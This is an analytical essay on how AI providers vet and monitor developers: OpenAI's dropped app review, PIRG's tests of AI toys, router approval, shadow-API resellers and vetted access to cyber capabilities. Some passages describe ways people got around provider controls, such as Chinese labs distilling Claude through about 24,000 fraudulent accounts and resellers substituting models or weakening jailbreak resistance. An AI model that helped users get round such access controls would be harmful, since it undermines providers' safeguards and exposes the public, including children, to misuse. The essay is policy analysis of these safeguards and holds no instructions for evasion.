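The figure of "hundreds" is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not say how many developers had access over the same period, or whether an "actor" was a developer, an applicant or an end user. It also did not separate those whom reviewers had turned away from those whom monitoring had caught later. The company believed its approach had reduced various harms compared with a more hands-off one, but it gave no measurements. It wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, but it does not appear to have published any for the API review.

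### An agreement that committed nobody

In June 2022 OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, jointly published preliminary recommendations for companies that offer language models (OpenAI, *Best practices for deploying language models*, 2022). They said providers should publish rules against material harm such as spam and fraud, and prohibit especially risky uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. They also recommended that providers test their models thoroughly, document known weaknesses, and disclose what they learned about misuse.

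A shared standard requiring all three companies to review every app could in principle have solved the collective action problem that Goldstein and colleagues describe, because a developer could not have escaped review by moving from one company to another. But the joint text that OpenAI hosts only lists approval before launch among the measures that enforcement "may include", next to rate limits, content filters and monitoring. A provider could therefore drop the review and still follow the recommendations, as OpenAI did within five months.

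### Why OpenAI gave up the review

On 25 October 2022, OpenAI began letting developers launch as soon as they submitted their app, provided it complied with the rules. Its App Registration form, which seems to date from this period, was much shorter than the old one. Developers wrote roughly two sentences, linked to a video, and confirmed that they were following the policy and sending an identifier for each end user. On 9 November OpenAI abolished registration too, saying it would instead rely on "a combination of automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations".

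OpenAI said the change would prevent misuse more effectively and create less friction for developers, according to a notice quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. It would obviously reduce friction. The claim about effectiveness needs more explanation than OpenAI gave, since a company can both review apps before launch and monitor them afterwards. Perhaps reviewers had been spending most of their time on harmless apps and could do more good by investigating suspicious traffic.

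Several news outlets treated the end of advance approval as new in March 2023, when OpenAI mentioned it alongside the launch of a cheaper model for developers. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributed the change to improved automated monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported that OpenAI also made the change because it had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps".

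A review can be useful even if it approves most applications, since most applicants are honest. Developers could also read the guidelines and abandon a forbidden idea before applying, or fix their app after a refusal and then count as approved. Much of the review's benefit may have come from these changes. But a high approval rate could equally mean that reviewers were approving apps they knew little about, and OpenAI did not release the figures that would help distinguish the two explanations.

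OpenAI probably had other motives that it did not spell out, and delay in reviewing applications is the most likely. The form promised an answer in about two days, but a developer in *New Open AI App Review Process* remembered "long delays". Not everyone in that discussion welcomed the change. One developer worried about spending months on an app and finding out only after launch that he had misunderstood the rules. Advance review gives a careful company some certainty, and under the new system the company had to take the risk of misreading the rules itself.

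The number of apps must have mattered too, but it probably didn't make the review unaffordable. If OpenAI had received 50,000 applications a year and spent half an hour on each, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 14 full-time reviewers. A company with OpenAI's ambitions could have hired that many. The review may have burdened developers more than OpenAI, because they had to wait for a decision every time they wanted to launch something.

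Competition is also a plausible motive. By 2022 a developer who disliked OpenAI's review could go to Cohere or AI21 Labs, or use an open-weight model such as GPT-J. In March 2023 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said one of its biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers". That fits a commercial explanation, but it does not show that the safety explanation was insincere. If OpenAI believed the review caught very little, dropping it would have seemed sensible on both commercial and safety grounds.

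### How OpenAI could have measured the effect

OpenAI has never published a comparison of the rate of serious violations per app before and after the review ended in November 2022. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway. ChatGPT appeared three weeks later and greatly increased interest in language models, and by the following March developers could buy a better model at a tenth of the earlier price. The rate might have risen because of new kinds of developers and users, or fallen because the models behaved better, even if ending the review had no effect.

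A small trial would have been much more informative. OpenAI could have chosen a few thousand low-risk applications, let a random half launch without review, and monitored them all the same way for six months. The difference in violations between the two groups would have been a fair estimate of the review's effect on apps of that kind. The trial would not have measured how many developers the review deterred from applying, or covered people like Rohrer who never applied. But OpenAI would have given up little by running it, because it was about to let everybody launch without review anyway.

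Without something like this, the evidence consists largely of OpenAI's own general statements and two news stories, about AI Dungeon and Project December. These stories probably make the review look worse than it was. Newspapers would not have covered a careless developer who was refused, added a filter and launched a safer product, or a scammer who read the form and gave up. The two cases don't show that the review prevented nothing, but they do suggest that it was weakest against misuse by an honest developer's users and against developers who ignored it.

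Since November 2026, OpenAI has required intermediaries to get approval in advance, which gives it another chance to collect better evidence. It could report how many intermediaries it refuses, how many change their safeguards to win approval, and how often the approved ones later break the rules.

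## How do model providers check developers today?

Since November 2022, developers have not needed OpenAI's permission to launch an ordinary app. OpenAI now relies on a sign-up form, identity checks for some models, a contract, and monitoring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI also sell developers access to their models. In March 2026, PIRG, the consumer group that had tested the talking bears, tried to sign up with all five companies.

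### PIRG's sign-up test

PIRG tested how model providers check developers and published the results in *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.* According to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked the testers "no substantive vetting questions" and requested nothing beyond basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models or whether their product was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

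PIRG also looked at toys already on sale and found more than two dozen whose makers advertised them as running on leading companies' models, according to the news report *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. The makers of at least five toys claimed to use Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors. These advertisements are weak evidence, since a toy maker may name a famous model that it doesn't use. But if even one of the Gemini claims is true, a Google customer is openly advertising a breach of Google's rules.

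The providers are stricter about their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. RJ Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Landymore it made no sense for companies without child-safe chatbots of their own to let anyone with a credit card build one for children. She said that in their place she would at least want a list of everyone who said they were making a product for kids.

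Such a list would be cheap and, I would guess, quite useful.

A careless developer has no reason to lie. A malicious one would, but a false answer would give the provider clear grounds for a ban. The list could also help monitors spot conversations, like the one about knives, that are unsuitable only for a child.

OpenAI replied to PIRG that its policies on minors apply to every developer using its API. It said it acts against developers it determines have broken the rules, and runs classifiers to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors. PIRG's test can't confirm or refute this, because it covered only the first few minutes of a developer's time on the platform. Admitting everyone at sign-up doesn't show whether a provider catches dangerous products later.

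### When OpenAI asks for documents

OpenAI asks some developers to prove who they are. When it announced this check in April 2025, it said a "small minority" of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies (Dataconomy, 2025). Dataconomy suggested that OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its intellectual property, after an investigation into whether a group linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had extracted data. Knowing who is behind an account helps with both problems.

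OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two kinds of check, and a product or model may require either or both:

- **Business verification** asks for the organisation's legal name and address, and accurate information about its activities or its intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and official documents, and may compare them with public records.
- **Identity verification** asks a person for an original government ID, such as a passport or driver's licence, and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI does not accept photocopies, student cards or digital ID cards.

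Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This makes it harder to return after a ban, because a banned developer needs somebody else's passport to regain access to a restricted model. That is probably a bigger obstacle than the labour of opening a new account, which Musser estimated at about $7, though a company could use another employee's passport.

The check applies only to particular models and features, so a developer that fails it can keep using whatever it could use before. One developer's forum post, *Organization verified but require a verification*, quotes an error message that restricts the image model gpt-image-1 to verified organisations. A toy maker may not need any restricted model, since Kumma ran on an older model.

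The check can also go wrong for honest customers. The forum poster's settings page already displayed "Organization Verified", but the API refused the request. OpenAI says its staff cannot manually override a verification result or give further details about a decision, although some applicants can retry or appeal.

The question about intended use matters more than the identity check for an honest company with a badly made toy, such as FoloToy. But the question helps only if OpenAI asks it of toy makers and somebody follows up on the answer.

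Anthropic also restricts access by location. A usage policy update that took effect on 12 November 2026 clarifies which people and businesses these restrictions cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

### The rules developers accept

All these companies have usage policies, but they have differed greatly in detail. For *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 AI companies as of April 2024. He read them line by line, listed 127 distinct prohibited uses, and recorded which policies named each one.

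Disinformation and harassment appeared in 26 of the 30 policies. Only 21 explicitly prohibited harm to children or child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's policy named 69 prohibited uses, while OpenAI's and Cohere's each named 46. Two startups had shorter lists: Reka's policy named 15 and Writer's named 14.

These totals measure how detailed a policy is more than how strict it is. Klyman counted a prohibition only if a policy used nearly identical wording, so a company that banned all illegal activity in one sentence could score lower than one that listed ten crimes. A long list does help a careless developer, who can look up whether a particular product is allowed.

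In 2024, few policies mentioned political content (nine), medical advice (eight), weapons (seven), surveillance (seven) or plagiarism (four). OpenAI's current policy covers all five in some form. For example, it forbids political campaigning and academic dishonesty, and it requires a licensed professional to be involved when a tool gives tailored advice that needs a licence.

OpenAI also bars developers from using its models to promote unhealthy dieting to children, shame them about their bodies, encourage dangerous challenges, or engage them in sexual or violent role-play. Kumma's sexual conversations would clearly break these rules. Its advice to look for knives in a kitchen drawer might not break them, since the policy's examples of unsuitable content are graphic self-harm, sex and violence.

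OpenAI's early guidelines specified how developers should build particular kinds of app, down to the number of tokens a summariser could accept. In October 2022 the company moved to what it called an outcomes-based approach, and since October 2025 one set of policies has covered all its products. Developers such as the toy maker now know what their products must not do, but have to work out how to prevent it.

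Developers must also pass some duties on to their users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require API customers to ensure that end users follow the API's documentation. Developers who use Prompt-to-Voice, which creates a synthetic voice from a written description, must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not copy a real person's voice without consent, and must hold their users to the same conditions.

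The terms also give companies worried about copyright suits a good financial reason to leave the filters on. OpenAI promises to cover its API customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer or its users disabled, ignored or failed to use the relevant safety features. It makes no comparable promise to a toy maker whose bear harms a child, so this incentive does little to protect children.

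Landymore notes that OpenAI has said toy makers are responsible for keeping minors safe. A sensible argument for this is that only the toy maker can test the finished toy. But a provider that delegates testing could still ask for evidence of it, and the four sign-up forms without vetting questions did not require any.

### What providers watch after sign-up

OpenAI said on 18 November 2026 that it now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It had strengthened its safeguards after a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

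That statement comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which is about containing the company's most capable models and preventing their misuse at scale. Broad coverage helps only with the harms a monitor is designed to detect. A monitor designed to catch a model breaking out of its test environment, or a customer planning a cyberattack, may not detect a talking toy bear that is too frank with a toddler.

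OpenAI closes accounts for misuse, and when it detects apparent child sexual abuse material, it also reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation. A report could stop an offender who would otherwise just move to another provider.

### Why intermediaries need approval again

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has again required advance approval for one group of customers, those whose services give other people direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives model routers and AI gateways as examples. A router typically lets a developer use many companies' models through one account.

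An app does not need approval just for using a model to power its own features, though the other usage policies still apply to it. A toy maker can therefore launch a bear without asking OpenAI, but the router that supplies the toy maker needs a review before it can open.

Approved intermediaries must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address OpenAI's concerns and coordinate enforcement. The Chinese business site Huxiu explains in *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) that coordinating enforcement is meant to stop a user banned by one intermediary from continuing through another.

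The main difficulty is that an intermediary's customers often share one key, the code that identifies an account to OpenAI. Suppose 10,000 developers use a router and one of them is writing malware. OpenAI sees one caller sending a mixture of requests. It can refuse individual suspicious requests, but it cannot easily tell whether 50 of them came from one persistent attacker or 50 curious students. If it revokes the key, it also cuts off the other 9,999 developers.

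Safety identifiers, the codes that distinguish one end user from another, let OpenAI connect requests from the same person without learning who that person is. But the intermediary assigns the codes, so someone who opens five accounts with a lax intermediary may look like five people to OpenAI.

This makes anonymous services a hard case. Huxiu describes b.ai, a router founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which lets customers log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. b.ai had more than two million users by early July 2026. Huxiu concludes that it must either change substantially or stop offering GPT models. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because a service can block an account without knowing its owner's name. But the block achieves very little if a banned user can create another anonymous account in a minute.

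The rule is also unlikely to affect the worst intermediaries. According to Huxiu, some resellers use pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. They have no reason to apply for approval and would not get it. OpenAI can look for the accounts they use, but it could do that before the rule.

Resellers may not supply the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study discussed by Huxiu, compared official APIs with unofficial resale services. The resold models performed up to 47.21% worse and failed 45.83% of the fingerprint tests, which check whether a model is the one its seller claims. Huxiu attributes the poorer answers mainly to resellers limiting computing time and processing the text further. That doesn't fully explain the failed fingerprint tests, so some sellers were probably substituting other models. When a seller does this,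 OpenAI has no traffic to monitor, and a toy maker that thinks it has bought GPT doesn't know what safeguards the model in its bear has.

Huxiu argues that OpenAI doesn't prohibit intermediaries altogether because their customers would switch to Claude, Gemini or a Chinese model with almost no effort, often without leaving the same router. It adds that approval makes intermediaries do some of OpenAI's policing. Huxiu is speculating about OpenAI's motives, but the incentives are real. A large router could lose business if OpenAI withdrew approval, so the threat should give it some reason to comply.

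People may disagree about which apps the rule covers. A chatbot app that forwards its users' messages to a model with few added instructions gives them nearly the same access as a router does. OpenAI's wording exempts apps that build a model into their features, but leaves OpenAI to decide when an app adds so little that it counts as an intermediary.

### Why a count of bans does not measure harm prevented

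In 2024 Klyman found that AI companies rarely disclosed how they enforced their usage policies. The number of accounts a company bans is a poor measure of harm.

The number of accounts a provider bans can far exceed the number of people it has stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider bans 500,000 accounts in six months, and that one spam operation opened 400,000 of them automatically. If the provider bans 250,000 accounts in the next six months, abuse may have halved, or the spammers may have become better at hiding. The total also mixes chatbot users with developers unless the provider separates them, and a ban for spam counts the same as a ban for helping somebody build a weapon.

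Figures on appeals have a similar problem. OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it has made a mistake. If 20,000 of the 500,000 banned customers appealed and 1,000 won, the provider would have admitted error in 5% of appeals and 0.2% of bans. The true error rate could be much higher, because many honest customers would go to a competitor instead of appealing.

A better figure would be the amount of harm that reached people with the checks in place, compared with the amount that would have reached them without. Nobody can observe the second amount directly, but a provider could measure its most important parts.

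Testers could first measure detection by setting up 100 simulated toy bears that break the rules, holding scripted conversations with them, and recording how many the provider catches within two weeks. The test would not need to involve children. If the provider caught 30, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on such products would be about 22% to 40%. PIRG tested three bears, one on each platform, which is too few to produce an estimate like this even if the testers had left them running.

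The same test could show whether Cross's list is useful. The testers could declare a random half of the bears as children's products at sign-up and say nothing about the rest. If the provider caught 20 of the 50 declared bears and 10 of the other 50, asking the question would appear to double the detection rate. The margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 18 percentage points either way, so several hundred bears would be better.

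The provider would also need to check, three months after banning real developers, how many of their products are still on sale, using any company's model, and whether those products still behave badly. If 900 products were unchanged after 1,000 bans, the bans would have dealt with only 100 products, barely more than the 90 repaired after 100 warnings.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". An outside group such as PIRG would therefore have to get OpenAI's permission or violate the policies to run the detection test and find out how well OpenAI enforces its rules.

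## What happens after a developer is refused or cut off?

OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models in mid-November 2025, after the company's Kumma bear had talked to testers about sex and matches. FoloToy was selling the bear again before the end of the month. PIRG later tested the bear and found it much improved, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to OpenAI's decision.

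### Kumma's suspension and return

PIRG published its tests of Kumma, a $99 bear, on 13 November. Murray and colleagues report that in conversations lasting up to an hour, the bear explained sexual positions and, unprompted, brought up role-play between teachers and students. The conversations passed through OpenAI's servers, but researchers who had bought the bear were the ones who noticed the problem.

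Harding (2025) reports in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* that OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, though NPR puts the suspension early in the following week. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma. Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that the company then stopped selling its whole range and announced a safety audit of every product.

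On Monday 24 November, FoloToy announced that it was resuming sales. In a LinkedIn statement the next day, it described a full week of review and testing, and pointed out that it was the only one of the three companies in PIRG's report to suspend sales voluntarily (MustShareNews, *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice*). The other two companies had less reason to stop, since their toys had behaved better.

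In December, PIRG found that the returned bear, Kumma, no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. PIRG tested Kumma again about a year later for its 2026 report, and the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they went on for a long time, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

### Which model came back with the bear?

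Reports from that November differ on which chatbot Kumma used when it went back on sale. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But for *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore checked the web portal where owners choose their bear's model and found two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when he asked whether OpenAI had restored access.

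If the bear was running on Coze, FoloToy had replaced its provider in less than two weeks. In that case, OpenAI would no longer have seen the conversations and could not have stepped in if the new safeguards had failed. Any improvement would have come from FoloToy or its new provider.

If the bear was running on GPT-5.1, OpenAI had most likely lifted the suspension, in effect using it as a warning. A temporary suspension is a sensible way to treat a careless company if someone checks the fix. It is less likely that FoloToy was reaching the models through another company's account, which would mean the suspension had failed.

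Both reports could also be right. Owners could choose between models, so Coze may have been the default and GPT-5.1 an option. But Coze is a platform for building chatbots, so its name doesn't show which model was answering, and a model listed in the menu may not have worked.

On any of these readings, FoloToy either came back or switched. In the *c × d × p × t* estimate of harm prevented, it counts towards *p* only because it repaired the bear. The suspension was also one of several pressures that fortnight, along with bad publicity, the approach of Christmas and a new generation of models. Landymore thinks FoloToy's overhaul mostly consisted of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. If he is right, a better model did more for children than the ban did, although the ban may have prompted the change.

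### A rabbit that OpenAI could not find

In December 2025, PIRG described similar conversations with the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy for children aged three and up. Its Chinese maker advertised it as running on GPT-4o mini. According to Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*, the bunny took about twenty minutes to reach sexual topics, compared with ten for Kumma.

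This time OpenAI did not announce a suspension. It told Harding that it was investigating, that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, and that it had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. Alilo might have bought access through an intermediary, opened an account under another name, or advertised a model it did not use. OpenAI would have to identify an account before it could suspend it.

Alilo said it was carrying out a rigorous review. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and told a researcher where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags.

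FoloToy fixed its product after losing access, while another toy maker that apparently kept its access failed again a year later. This is the closest the toy cases come to a comparison, and it favours revocation. But it involves only two companies, and FoloToy had also received far more bad press.

The 2026 tests give less reason to think that suspensions deter other developers. PIRG tested seven toys, and a newcomer, the GoLabs AI Panda, gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives. GoLabs could easily have read about FoloToy's suspension a year earlier. Campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site that month, so cutting off one developer at a time would be slow even if each case went as well as Kumma's.

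By 3 December 2026, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Alilo and GoLabs, according to a list from the advocacy group Fairplay cited in Giella (2026), *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. The article also reports Amazon's statement that brands must get its approval before selling AI toys. Amazon did not need to know which model a toy used. The measure was blunt, since it also removed toys from Miko, which says PIRG's 2026 report named it as the platform with the most consistent safeguards. It was also incomplete, as Fairplay found that Amazon had missed a few AI toys and that eBay had not taken similar action.

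### The chatbot that imitated a candidate

In January 2024, days before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI removed the account of a startup called Delphi. Delphi had built Dean.Bot, which imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic candidate for president, in conversations with voters. OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning and imitating a person without consent. Delphi built the bot for We Deserve Better, a super PAC, which is a campaign group that may not coordinate its spending with the candidate.

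The Washington Post reported at the time that the super PAC had asked Delphi to replace OpenAI's technology with open-source models. The bot ran briefly without ChatGPT before Delphi took it down in response to the suspension.

Delphi therefore had a working substitute but gave up anyway, probably because it also sold digital copies of other people. A dispute with OpenAI could have cost it more than one campaign bot was worth. Jason Rohrer, who had no such business to protect, kept Project December running on weaker models after OpenAI cut it off.

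It is unclear how much harm this revocation prevented. The bot told users that it was not the real Phillips, and nobody has shown that it misled a voter.

### Barred laboratories and 24,000 accounts

Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI laboratories used Claude anyway. They wanted its answers for *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these laboratories to distill Claude.

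Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it has high confidence in these attributions, which rest on technical traces and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had observed the same activity.

The 24,000 accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a popular chatbot app could generate in minutes. Monitoring each account separately would not have revealed unusual volume in many of them. Replacing all 24,000 would cost about $168,000 at Musser's estimate of about $7 per banned account. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a company that trains large models could afford it.

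Anthropic released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers delayed MiniMax's access by less than a day. Unauthorised users have also gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reserved for selected organisations.

These figures measure evasion rather than harm. Many of the exchanges concerned coding and data analysis and would have been unremarkable from any other customer. Anthropic thinks that models trained on Claude's answers are unlikely to keep its safeguards, but it has a commercial reason to object and did not publish tests of the laboratories' models to support the prediction. Still, all three laboratories release open-weight models. If Claude's answers did improve those models, a developer that Anthropic had refused could later get some of the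 benefit by downloading them.

Anthropic responded with stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people had most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest customers who use these routes therefore face stricter checks too. Anthropic also began sharing technical warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers, which should make it harder for a banned customer to open an account elsewhere.

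Anthropic could recognise these campaigns because they produced huge numbers of similar requests aimed at the same few skills. A toy maker that came back through a reseller after a ban would produce no such pattern. Its requests would look like children's chatter, mixed in with the reseller's other traffic.

### What refused customers get from a reseller

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigates services that resell well-known models where the official companies do not sell them. These services, which the paper calls *shadow APIs*, use their own credentials and do not disclose where their access comes from.

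The researchers began with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024 that had published code. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the web addresses of those shadow APIs, added any new services they found, and repeated the search until they found no more. They ended up with 17 services and 187 papers.

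The customers in this sample were researchers, mostly at institutions in places such as China where access to some models is restricted. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. Four of the services had closed by the time the results were written up.

To find out what these services were selling, the authors bought access to eight models from each of three services and compared them with the official versions. Eleven of the 24, the 45.83% that Huxiu quotes, failed a fingerprint test based on a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. When the authors tried the test on models whose identity they knew, it was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine ones, so errors could explain perhaps one of the eleven failures.

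Of the eleven offerings that failed, four matched small open-weight models from other companies, including two that the services had sold as GPT-5. Another four matched a larger or newer model from the right company, and the other three were different versions of DeepSeek's models.

The thirteen offerings that passed suggest that someone trying to get around a refusal has slightly better than even odds of receiving the advertised model, although three of the thirteen deviated noticeably from the official version. A correct fingerprint did not guarantee good answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, against 84% through Google. According to the paper, the services may have reduced the model's reasoning time to save money. A service's price also did not predict its accuracy.

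The resold models were not consistently more dangerous. Researchers tried several known methods of getting models to answer harmful requests, and scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. With one method, one service's GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 and the official model scored 0.02, both very low. With another, resold copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.67, compared with 0.90 for the official model. A model that gives worse answers in general may also be worse at answering harmful questions.

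The study tested only three services, between September and December 2025, and does not claim that the other fourteen behave the same way. It found the services through academic code, so its sample may also miss the sellers that scammers prefer.

Resale weakens a provider's protection against some harms more than others. If a reseller passes requests to the genuine model, someone who asks for help with a nerve agent avoids the provider's customer check, but the model can still refuse. The model's safeguards help less with a talking toy bear, because the danger comes from the listener being a child, and the reseller removes that information.

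### When an older model is good enough

A refused developer may not need the provider's model, since open-weight models are also available. At the end of 2026, the best of these are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models on sale. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, but approved customers can't buy those either.

A lag of a few months makes no difference to a toy. Open-weight models overtook GPT-4o, Kumma's original default, long ago, and even a small one may be good enough for a toy. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini, the model that Alilo advertised, with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model that can run on a good gaming computer. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and Qwen 42.9%. Qwen did much worse at competition mathematics, scoring 3.3% against 14.4%, but a toy for four-year-olds doesn't need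 that skill.

Most of the harms that providers' policies name don't require a very capable model. Spam, fake reviews, romance scams, sexual role-play and impersonation of politicians all need fluent text, which open-weight models have produced for years. A developer who is refused access may find such a product harder to build, but can usually still build it.

For harms that need the newest abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, a delay of a few months can be valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closed models can find a certain kind of flaw from January and open-weight models from July, and that attackers with this ability would do $10 million of damage a month. Perfect gating would prevent $60 million of damage before July. If software companies used those six months to fix half of the vulnerable systems, the delay would also prevent half of the damage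 over the following year, another $60 million. If they fixed nothing, the damage would only start six months later.

Distillation could shorten the delay, because the barred laboratories' open-weight models would catch up sooner.

### Harms with no developer to cut off

Restricting developers' access cannot prevent harm from the provider's own chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. He used ChatGPT directly, so there was no outside developer whose access OpenAI could have refused.

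Like Kumma's, the case points to a weakness in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in them, and PIRG saw this happen with the bear. A model whose safeguards held up better during an hour-long conversation would protect both ChatGPT's users and toy owners, while vetting toy makers would protect only the toy owners.

Providers also cannot cut off companies that train and run their own models. Murray and colleagues mention that PIRG had seen safeguards weaken in a similar way in chatbot "therapists" on Character.AI, a companion service. Its founders built it on their own models, so neither OpenAI nor any other outside provider could have cut it off. The same is true of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax when they offer chatbots to the public.

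Other harms come from parts of a product that don't use the language model. In PIRG's 2026 tests, a robotic pet called Ropet photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in a "Minor Mode" that its maker claims prevents new photos. If a model provider revoked access, such a toy would stop talking but might well keep taking pictures. Ropet and Curio's rocket also listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. In 2025, PIRG found that the Miko 3 robot rewarded children with virtual gems for playing every day.

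### Whom does the friction stop?

Supporters of gating can accept that alternatives exist but argue that most people take the easy route and will often abandon a bad idea if it becomes slow, expensive or unreliable. How far this is true depends on the developer.

FoloToy is good evidence that friction works on careless companies. But such a company can switch to another model, which limits its loss from a ban. Suppose a ban costs a toy maker a week's sales of 300 bears at $99, plus $10,000 to switch models, or about $40,000. If the company sees only a one in ten chance that anybody will notice the fault, its expected loss is $4,000, which is less than the $5,000 that testing would cost. Friction works on careless developers mostly after somebody has caught them, as PIRG did with the toys.

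Opportunistic developers would run a dubious product if it were easy but will not go to much trouble. The reseller study suggests that a ban could deter quite a few of them. A developer who relies on a shadow API will find it hard to keep paying customers, because the API may vanish, nobody can say who owns it, and its model may give far worse answers than the real one. Propagandists apparently stayed with ChatGPT, contrary to Musser's calculations, which supports the same conclusion. But renting an open-weight model from a reputable hosting company has none of these drawbacks, so a ban is a strong deterrent only if the product needs a particular closed model.

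Determined and well-funded developers will accept the expense of getting around a ban, as MiniMax seems to have done. That doesn't mean every malicious person will. A lone attacker has less money than an AI laboratory, fewer colleagues, and more to fear from leaving a name or a payment record. A second or third obstacle may be enough to stop such a person, though nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

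When a provider cuts off an honest developer because some of its users misbehave, all the other users lose a working product, and those who misbehaved can open another app in a minute. Harding recalls that the $800 Moxie robots stopped working when their maker, Embodied, went out of business, and parents had to explain to their children that they could no longer talk to the robots. Families would be in the same position if a provider suddenly disconnected every talking toy bear of one brand.

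For a careless or honest company, a warning with a short deadline would often be better than immediate suspension, which should be kept for cases where children are in danger now. Either way, the provider should test the repaired product before it restores full access. PIRG retested FoloToy's Kumma bear in December 2025 by talking to it again. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of FoloToy's suspension, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also tested the bear.

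## Does it work better to reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted customers?

A toy maker that is refused access to one model can easily find another, but far fewer models have abilities such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reserved more and more of these abilities for customers they had checked, and sold models with tighter restrictions to nearly everyone else. This is called *vetted access*.

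Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, describes how this can work. A company first tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could, the company can limit that capability to vetted users and uses. It can also protect the model from theft, monitor its use and train it to refuse harmful requests. Because the vetting applies only to the dangerous capability, a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't need to be vetted.

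Reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted customers makes screening much more accurate. In the earlier example, a check that catches 80% of harmful applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of honest ones screened 100,000 developers, of whom 500 were harmful, and only about 17% of its refusals were right. If all 500 harmful developers want the dangerous capability but only 2,000 honest ones do, the check still refuses 400 harmful developers but wrongly refuses just 40 honest ones, so 91% of its refusals are right. However, it also admits 100 harmful developers, who get the dangerous capability they wanted.

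### From a passport photo to a security key

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from an honest programmer or a thief.

Under OpenAI's pilot, individuals could get fewer refusals by proving their identity. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that this meant sending a photo of a government ID to a company called Persona. Security teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI still prohibited all of these users from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

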